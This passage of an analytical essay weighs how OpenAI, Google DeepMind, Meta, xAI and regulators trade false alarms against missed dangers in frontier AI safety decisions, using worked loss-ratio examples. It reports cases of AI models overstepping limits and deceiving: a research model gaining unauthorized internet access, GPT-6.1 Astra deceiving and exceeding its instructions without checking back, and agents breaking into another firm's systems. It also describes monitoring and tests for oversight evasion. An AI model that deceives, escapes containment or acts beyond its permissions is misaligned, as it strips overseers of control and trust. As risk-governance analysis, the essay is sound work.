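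OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra because the model *might* be Critical. Some Astra training met that standard and continued, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused.

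It is debatable whether this satisfied the framework. The duty to halt development applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. But the company had expected to update the framework before reaching that level, and it was still promising a revision eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached it. A rule that applied when OpenAI could not rule out Critical would have been less open to dispute.

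The same post contains a rule of that kind for a smaller decision. OpenAI's monitoring systems alert staff when a model in training seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) reported the rule as a duty to pause immediately. How cautious the rule is depends on how sure staff must be to meet the word "conclusively". Requiring them to be 95% sure implies a loss ratio of 19 to 1, and requiring 99% implies 99 to 1. The rule is practical for OpenAI because a needless pause may lose only hours of work. The monitoring is a larger burden, since it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, whether or not anything is wrong.

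After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it released the model with stronger safeguards within days. It later gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported both ratings in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). In every completed run, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help, with their safeguards off and nobody defending it.

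OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High because it was unsure whether the model had a dangerous ability, but rated Astra Critical because by September it was nearly sure that Astra did. Adding safeguards to a model that almost certainly has a dangerous ability shows very little about a developer's error preference, since even a developer with a loss ratio of 1 to 1 would do it. OpenAI was still uncertain whether the safeguards would hold, and its decision to release Astra rather than withhold it depended on that probability. The framework's only standard for it is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

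### A second pause and a cancelled release

Later that month a research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This too put the burden of proof on going ahead, though OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be.

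During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

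The same trait may therefore have made the model both more valuable and more dangerous. OpenAI could not remove the danger by blocking certain topics, as it had with biology, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do so in any task. Jain's "bar" was presumably a set of test results, but OpenAI did not publish the bar or how far the model fell short of it.

On the day of that announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is a full, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match those industries' rigor. By November it had begun to use them. OpenAI's *Managing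 frontier AI risk* describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A safety case reverses the default by requiring the developer to argue for going ahead. It doesn't settle which error to prefer, because someone must still decide how strong the argument has to be. The 35-second stop affects that preference more directly. A missed danger does less harm if OpenAI can catch and halt the run quickly, and a false alarm is less disruptive if OpenAI can easily restart a harmless run.

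### One loss ratio or several

The decisions differed in what OpenAI did not know and in what it gave up:

| Decision | Main uncertainty | Choice | Cost accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Could it help a novice make a weapon? | Release with safeguards | Some harmless questions refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Had it reached Critical? | Slow down | Weeks of delay |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Would the safeguards hold? | Release with safeguards | Some risk of serious misuse |
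| Training, September 2026 | Would a model get out again? | Pause | Less than two weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Would its misbehaviour do serious harm? | Withhold | A cancelled release |

The release of GPT-6 Astra and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra are the best decisions to compare, because both times OpenAI chose between releasing a model with safeguards and not releasing it. OpenAI published neither the chance it gave that Astra's safeguards would fail badly nor the chance it gave that GPT-6.1 would do serious harm. If it put these at 5% and 20%, the release implies a loss ratio of at most 19 to 1 and the cancellation one of at least 4 to 1, so any ratio in between fits both decisions. If it put the chance of Astra's safeguards failing at 25% instead, the release implies a ratio of at most 3 to 1, and no single ratio fits both.

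There is no reason to expect a single ratio, because the loss from a false alarm would have differed each time. Astra was OpenAI's new flagship, while GPT-6.1 was an upgrade to a model already on sale, and a further upgrade came out in November. Suppose the loss from needless withholding would have been 10 units for Astra and 1 for GPT-6.1, and the loss from wrongly releasing either would have been 50. The ratios are then 5 to 1 and 50 to 1, even though the company's view of the harm is the same. Delay may also have been unusually harmless that autumn. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing its next product.

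The harm from a miss also depends on the type of danger. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI can't take the help back. It has more chance to limit the damage when a model oversteps its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI described a limited, monitored deployment in which it noticed problems, paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. That makes a miss less harmful, provided the model does nothing irreversible first. A false alarm about cyber capabilities also does more harm, because people who defend networks can use the same model to find and repair flaws. These differences would justify a higher ratio for biology than for cybersecurity. OpenAI's decisions are consistent with that but don't establish it, since it released models with safeguards in both fields.

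OpenAI's restrictions in August and September could reflect growing caution, or equally an unchanged preference applied to new evidence of danger. Its agents had broken into another firm's systems, and a research model had then got online. Either event would raise any sensible estimate of danger, and a higher estimate leads to more restrictions at the same loss ratio. Outside pressure may also have contributed. Beaumont notes that OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

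The effect of competition is harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary for itself, and that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI's framework also allows it, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Still, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold while its main rival carried on, so competition probably did not decide everything.

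There is better evidence that competition enters OpenAI's calculation. According to Siddiqui, its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival developers. A joint pause would prevent roughly the same dangers at OpenAI as a pause by OpenAI alone, but the company would not fall behind. If OpenAI would accept a joint pause but not a solo one for that reason, then much of the harm it sees in a false alarm is the loss of its lead, and its loss ratio would change with how close its rivals were.

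## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: an early alert, a burden of proof and a numerical limit

A developer can favour one error over the other without calling a decision precautionary. Google DeepMind does this by choosing how early a warning goes off, and Meta by choosing how much evidence it needs before it calls a model dangerous. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits on test scores for a time.

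All three companies revised their frameworks in 2026. The current documents appear to be Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April; Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of 7 April; and the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The xAI framework no longer contains the company's two limits.

### Google DeepMind: the width of a margin

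Google DeepMind's main thresholds are *Critical Capability Levels*, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. The company assesses models only at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between two assessments. To prevent this, it sets *alert thresholds* below each level, intended to warn it when a model might reach that level before the next assessment. It calls the gap between the two a "safety buffer". When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it also described frequent testing as a way to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

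An invented example shows what the width of the gap does. Suppose a model reaches a critical level when it scores 80 on some test. Before the next assessment, further work adds 5 points to 60% of models, 15 points to 30% and 25 points to 10%. Take 300 models, 100 each with scores of 50, 60 and 70. By the next assessment, 40 of those at 70 will have reached the critical level, along with 10 of those at 60 and none of those at 50. If the developer restricts every model that sets off the alert, the results are:

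| Alert set at | Margin | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | 0 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 points | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 points | 150 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 points | 250 | 0 |

The first 10 points of margin prevent 40 misses and cause 60 false alarms, or 1.5 for each miss prevented. The next 10 points prevent the remaining 10 misses but cause 90 more false alarms, or 9 for each miss prevented. A developer that chooses a 10-point margin therefore has a loss ratio between 1.5 and 9 to 1, and one that chooses 20 points has a ratio of at least 9 to 1. Going to 30 points only adds false alarms, so no ratio justifies it.

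The right margin also depends on how fast models improve. If every gain in the example doubled, a 20-point margin would miss 40 models instead of none. Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alerts if progress makes the buffer too small.

The framework doesn't specify how wide the buffer should be. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but not automatically to a restriction. A needless alert may take up only some staff time, so even a developer with a low loss ratio could reasonably set a wide margin. The company's decision after the alert about whether the model has reached the critical level is more revealing. If it decides that the model has reached none of the critical levels, it deems the risk acceptable.

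According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' documents, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that its mitigations remained active. The alert required Google to examine the model more closely, but not to withhold it.

Google DeepMind has also changed what may follow an alert. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the response to a model still quite distant from a critical level might be extra testing, to flag when it needed stronger safeguards. Under version 3.1, the response may include "updating the alert threshold", provided the risks remain acceptable. In the example, raising the alert from 60 to 70 would avoid 90 false alarms and allow 10 misses. That may be sensible if an alert keeps going off for plainly harmless models,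 but a company that raised the threshold after every alert would eventually have no buffer left. Outsiders would struggle to tell these two cases apart. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but its main criticism is that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds called *Tracked Capability Levels*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes assessments against both kinds of threshold. One tracked level covers models so good at evading oversight that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" them significantly undermining human control. Doubt counts against the model here, as it did under Anthropic's old rule. But the company can accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the harmful tendencies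 that would make those abilities dangerous.

Google DeepMind comes closest to declaring an error preference in its recommendations for how well developers should protect model weights. For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it advises against the higher levels of security, because defenders can adapt and the "costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. For models that could fully automate the work of its own AI research teams, it recommends exceptional security even if those costs are substantial. It gives a miss more weight relative to a false alarm in the second case than in the first, but does not say how much more.

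### Meta: what it takes to call a model dangerous

Under its first framework, Meta (2025) would stop development, its strictest response, only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. One scenario was a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Meta rated a model "high" risk if it gave significant help without enabling a whole scenario, and would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate.

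Meta's reason was that the same ability can do good or harm. It wanted to judge whether a model would actually enable a catastrophe, because it thought "over-ascribing risk" based on a single capability would hinder useful innovation. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes such thresholds as an attempt to accommodate AI's dual uses. There is also a good argument for the word "uniquely", because if people can already do the same damage with other tools, withholding one more model prevents little harm. Google DeepMind reasons similarly when it counts the added risk as low because other public models are as capable and have few safeguards.

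But the rule required Meta to establish danger before it stopped development, the reverse of Anthropic's old rule. A model stayed out of the critical category unless the company concluded that it *would* enable a scenario. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, complained that Meta had not explained "uniquely", leaving it unclear whether a model would count if a rival's model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. It also objected that a model had to have all the abilities a scenario required, so one that helped with a single important step might be exempt from some of the mitigations.

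Requiring several findings at once reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a scenario requires three abilities, each with its own test. Each test detects its ability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 20% of models that don't, and the tests err independently.

| Rule for flagging a model | Misses among models with all three abilities | False alarms among models with none |
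|---|---|---|
| All three tests positive | 27% | 0.8% |
| At least one test positive | 0.1% | 49% |

In Meta's procedure, finding all the abilities only prompted a further evaluation, which gave a dangerous model another chance to slip through.

Version 2 makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous, but also makes the stated response milder:

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
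| Critical | Release would uniquely enable a scenario: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one: develop with mitigations |
| High | Model gives significant help: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |

Meta now defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome, and "uniquely enabling" as being an essential controlling factor. It still starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities they require, and it still considers only outcomes that people could not bring about without AI. The milder responses differ less from the original ones than their labels suggest, because the first framework also let Meta proceed once it had adequate mitigations.

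Meta shifted the burden of proof more clearly, and now designs its evaluations to "validate the absence of risk". In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and will not deploy it in that form until the company has finished harder tests. Meta thus accepts a possible false alarm, but only until those tests are finished.

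Meta applied version 2 of its framework to Muse Spark in April. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says Meta was "unable to rule out" that the model could materially contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe. Meta therefore rated the model high risk, then released it after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". In July, Meta reported the same doubt about cyberattacks in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The first framework called for a finding that a model *provides* significant help, so Meta could have given a lower rating on the same evidence.

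Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* calls the new framework "more rigorous", which seems right about the burden of proof. Meta still has not published a probability for "moderate", so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt about the safeguards it will accept.

### xAI: limits on two test scores

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model:

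- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal test of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with SecureBio.
- It had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

The biology and chemistry limit measures how often safeguards fail on a set of questions. MASK measures a model's tendency to lie, which xAI tracked because it thought deception might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. xAI said it used benchmarks to measure its models' safety "transparently". It also argued that AI has too many possible uses to anticipate easily, and that scenarios for losing control are speculative and hard to specify. A company can at least measure a test score before release. In a revision dated 30 December, xAI (2025) kept both limits and planned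 to add more.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the limits "near-meaningless" and argued that meeting them was little evidence of safety. It also said that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This objection is reasonable, because a model could be honest in a short conversation and still do great damage when acting on its own. However, a high rate of lying would be a reason to trust a model's other test results less.

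The post also pointed out that xAI had made an exception. xAI had written that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The published limit contained no exception for coding models.

### Why a score limit is not a loss ratio

xAI's figures of "1 in 20" and "1 in 2" are shares of test answers. A break-even probability is the chance that a model is dangerous, so "1 in 20" does not imply a break-even probability of 5%, or the corresponding loss ratio of 19 to 1, and "1 in 2" does not mean that xAI considered the two errors equally bad. The figures are also not limits on expected harm, because they include neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its severity.

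The same score can allow very different amounts of harm. Suppose a model answers each restricted question 5% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Someone who needs the answers to five particular questions, and can ask each only once, has a chance of about 3 in 10 million. The model would be dangerous if one answer were enough to make a weapon, but perhaps not if a weapon required all five.

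The choice of test matters as much as the number. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model violated its refusal policy on at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when users tried to get around its safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the rate was 30%. The 1-in-20 limit may have been meant for a different test, but the model would have met such a limit on the chat requests and far exceeded it on AgentHarm.

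Companies can also set different limits on the same test. One example Meta gives of its criteria for models above a certain level of ability is a score of at least 40% on MASK, where higher scores mean more honesty. All five models in Meta's July report would pass. Four scored between 89% and 96%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%. Gemini would fail xAI's limit if the other 59.5% of its answers counted as dishonest.

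Most importantly, xAI limited only one kind of error. Its biology and chemistry test included harmless questions, but it set no limit on how many of those a model could refuse. A model that refused every question would have passed. Meta's July report gives both error rates for one test of cyber misuse:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
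| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 2.2% |

Meta ran this comparison, and its rivals may deliberately permit requests that Meta counts as misuse. Still, only Muse Spark would meet a 1-in-20 limit on successful attacks, and it also refuses harmless requests most often. As with OpenAI's filters, we can't tell from the error rates alone whether that is a good trade-off.

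xAI's limits did have one advantage over the vaguer language in other frameworks: critics could hold a result against them. That is how the post could object to the exception for Grok Code Fast 1. The version of June 2026 replaced them with "risk tiers" and "safety margins" that have no numbers attached, and xAI gave no reason in it for the change. xAI now undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, which are closer to what a loss ratio requires than a score on MASK. But it does not state what combination of the two it would accept. The next month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade and Meta from sixth to fourth, though the index covers much more than these documents.

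## Proposals and laws that put a number on acceptable risk

xAI put its limits on test scores. Regulators in older industries limit harm itself. American aviation guidance, for instance, says that failures which would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI developers could work with limits of this kind.

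A risk threshold for AI might forbid releasing a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. That is easier to measure than risk, but it is an imperfect guide to harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

A developer could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the harm from each model before release and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. It could also use the threshold indirectly, by working out how capable a model would have to be for the harm to exceed the limit and setting its capability threshold there. Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect use for now, and even then they want the limit to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded the limit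 might have to notify its board or run more tests.

They hesitate mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is no accident record to draw on, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. A firm limit would also reward a company for producing low estimates. But a company that sets its limit in advance can't decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable. It can also apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological risks, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect the other.

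Uncertainty about risk is a weaker argument for capability thresholds than it seems, because whoever sets one still has to judge how much harm an ability would lead to, usually without writing the estimate down. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether an ability *could* cause great harm and seldom ask how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict and produce false alarms.

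### Cyberattacks: from a dollar estimate to a common floor

Two years later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to do the calculation. They wanted minimum thresholds, or *floors*, that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check, so that no company could gain an advantage by weakening its own. For each type of attack, they start from

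expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

For cyberattacks, they begin with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack. For password theft through fake messages, for example, they estimate 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, or $80 billion a year. They then assume that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add 20% more attempts if anyone could use it, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. The result is 16 million more attempts, 1.92 million more successes and $19.2 billion of added harm. Across all ten types, they estimate that the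 model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

For a limit, they borrow $1 billion from the definition of a catastrophe in California law. To stay under it, the company would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what open public access would allow. The result depends heavily on who can use the model:

| Access | Added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
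| Anyone can download the model | $136 billion | $27 billion to $272 billion |
| Public access through the company | $68 billion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39 billion | $8 billion to $79 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.3 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.6 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The more than hundredfold difference between filtered access and vetted access comes from Anterola and colleagues' guesses about how well each keeps criminals out, as they acknowledge. Replacing the guesses would take audits of how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users evade the monitoring and how easily someone could steal the model. They also adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have two estimates for one important success rate, 60% and 8.4%.

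They make a strong claim only about public access, where the estimate exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime costs as little as $100 billion. That claim seems fairly safe, but the range in the table varies only the baseline and keeps their assumption that the model adds between 2% and 20% more attempts, depending on the type of attack. The law's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a great many small crimes.

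The floor they propose is a test of ability. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold that such a result could trigger, so the two models' developers responded differently to similar abilities.

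Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this floor doesn't follow from the dollar figures. By their estimate, a model that always failed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion a year, fifty times the limit, yet the floor would allow it. The limit would thus rule out many weaker models that the floor allows. Anyone who trusted the estimate would want a much lower floor, and the limit would be of little use without that trust.

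The floor also contains an unstated error preference. The rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the type of interval the proposal uses, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero and trigger the floor. The chance of triggering it therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the floor in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. More runs mean fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and the proposal says only that evaluators should fix the number beforehand.

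### Biology and automated research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues count casualties instead of dollars. They split an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. If the later stages together succeed once in 10,000 tries (an invented figure), a model that raises the chance of success at the first stage from 45% to 90% doubles the overall chance, but only from 0.0045% to 0.009%. They warn that the overall chance may not stay low, because AI design tools and automated laboratories are starting to lower the practical barriers too.

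They give no floor that a company could apply today. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a base rate, and no existing test is at once widely validated, still hard for current models and relevant to the whole attack. The main missing input is expert estimates of how much AI helps with acquiring, preparing and delivering a biological agent.

Instead, the paper offers a specification for a future floor. Analysts would simulate many combinations of the experts' estimates, and the floor would apply if the increase in the chance of success exceeded some multiple, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. That requires at least a tenth of the simulations to exceed 2. If the simulations are a fair guide to the odds, the developer would therefore have to act once there was a 10% chance that the model doubled the risk. This is a break-even probability of 10%, or a loss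 ratio of 9 to 1. At the 95th percentile, the ratio would be 19 to 1. The paper doesn't discuss the choice of percentile in these terms, although the percentile may be the most consequential number in the specification.

AI that speeds up AI research has no obvious path to a particular harm, so the floor concerns the speed of progress. A model would cross it by making progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. This figure reconciles Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic's requires double speed for a year, which yields one extra year of progress. OpenAI's requires five times the speed "for several months", which also yields one extra year if "several" means three ((5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1).

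To measure speed, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor.

Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding formulation so that every company could accept it, but it misses more dangers. If progress doubled and stayed doubled for five years, it would meet Anthropic's threshold after one year but would never meet the common floor. The measure is also a lagging indicator, like much of Anthropic's own evidence, and it cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues argue, however, that unusually fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause.

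### What a ceiling leaves out

Aviation's limit has advantages that these floors lack. A flight-hour is a clear unit, and there are a great many of them. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year (an invented figure), the limit would allow one failure of a given kind every 20 years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that established fields such as nuclear engineering can often estimate risk from past rates of component failure, whereas estimates for AI are mostly qualitative. AI also has no agreed unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues suggest limits per year, but point out that someone could take several years to develop a biological weapon.

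A risk limit differs from a loss ratio, even if the risk can be measured perfectly. A limit such as "no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe" applies regardless of what the developer would give up by restricting the model. To use invented figures, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Needlessly restricting model A would cost $0.1 billion, because similar models are on sale, and needlessly restricting model B would cost $10 billion, because it is speeding up medical research. The loss ratios are 1,000 to 1 and 10 to 1, and the break-even probabilities of catastrophe are 0.1% and 9.1%.

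If each model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the 1% ceiling permits both, although restricting A would lose less on average. If the chance is 5%, the ceiling forbids both, although releasing B would lose less on average. The ceiling gives the same answers as the break-even rule only where the loss ratio is 99 to 1.

Ceilings do have advantages. A ceiling protects people from having their lives traded for someone else's gain, since the people model B might kill are not necessarily the people it would cure. It is also harder to argue around, because a company that had to weigh benefits against risks could always claim larger benefits.

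The consequences of a false alarm can still influence where a regulator sets a ceiling. Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in setting it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safeguards, and what ratio of misses to false alarms to expect. On the third, they recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is graver or harder to reverse. They come close to asking for an error preference. But once a regulator has combined all three choices into a single ceiling, readers cannot work out any of them from the published number.

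For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits in use that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The spread may reflect differences both in what the activities are worth and in caution, but the numbers don't show how much each contributes. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Shipping is a rare case where regulators tried to weigh costs and benefits systematically.

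Several industries partly fill the gap by using two limits. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean ten times the benefit, operators would have to spend up to $10 to prevent $1 of expected harm. Such a published multiple would be much closer to a loss ratio than any ceiling is, because it relates the cost of precaution to the harm prevented.

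### What developers must disclose

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories that develop the most advanced models must define measurable risk tiers, based on what models can do, and justify how these keep risk acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but have to fix it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

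The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after testing, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. As Google DeepMind's early alerts showed, the width of a margin reflects how many false alarms a developer will accept to avoid a miss. The developer has to give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. The public gets a summary at most, without commercially sensitive information. European officials may therefore learn enough to estimate a developer's error preference, particularly if the margin is a number. But the Code doesn't require developers to estimate the harm from a needless restriction, so officials would still lack one of the two quantities in the ratio.

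California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that large developers must publish a framework covering, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Legislature adds that they must publish a report with each new model, stating whether the model reached any of those thresholds.

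Anterola and colleagues summarise the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a risk that could contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds describe severity, while SB 53's disclosure duties leave each developer to decide what probability of such an event it will accept. The duties also don't require it to disclose how much worse one of the two errors is than the other.

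SB 53 may discourage precise declarations. Anterola and colleagues note that it penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing any shared standard. The state could enforce a promise to keep the risk below 1% much more easily than a promise to keep it "acceptable". xAI dropped its two limits six months after the law took effect. The timing doesn't prove that the law was the reason, but a cautious lawyer could well have advised the change.

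### Private and public losses

Both the Code and SB 53 let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, though much of the harm would fall on other people. An invented example shows how much smaller the developer's losses can be than society's. The figures for society include the developer's own losses.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
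| Cost of a missed danger | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Loss ratio | 25 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Break-even probability | 3.8% | 0.5% |

Releasing the model is better for both the developer and society if the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.5%, and restricting it is better for both if the chance is above 3.8%. Between those figures, release is better for the developer but worse for society. At 2%, releasing the model costs the developer $0.1 billion on average, and restricting it costs almost $0.2 billion. For society as a whole, release costs $2 billion on average and restriction costs $0.49 billion. By releasing the model, the developer therefore saves about $0.1 billion while society loses about $1.5 billion. This could happen even if the developer tested carefully, estimated the danger honestly and followed its declared ratio of 25 to 1 exactly.

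Making developers pay for the harm would narrow the gap. In the example, a developer's own ratio would reach 200 to 1 if it expected to lose $40 billion from a missed danger, rather than $5 billion. That is less than the full $100 billion because the developer also bears only part of the cost of a false alarm. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and a court might struggle to trace an attack to one model.

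Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, also thinks the acceptable balance of risks and benefits is ultimately a matter for public debate, not for developers alone.

A regulator would still have to estimate the other half of the ratio, the cost of a false alarm, correctly. Lost revenue is a poor measure of that cost to society, because much of the value of a scientific advance never reaches the company that built the model. If the false alarm in the example cost society $5 billion instead of $0.5 billion, society's ratio would fall to 20 to 1 and its break-even probability would rise to 4.8%. At probabilities between 3.8% and 4.8%, the developer would then hold back a model that the public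 would be better off having. This is a real possibility for cyberattacks, because the models are so useful to defenders. Anterola and colleagues don't include this benefit in their $67.9 billion, and they calculate that the total would fall to about $43 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the harm from the less sophisticated attacks.

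## Central banks: the proposal to announce a loss function and Norway's published weights

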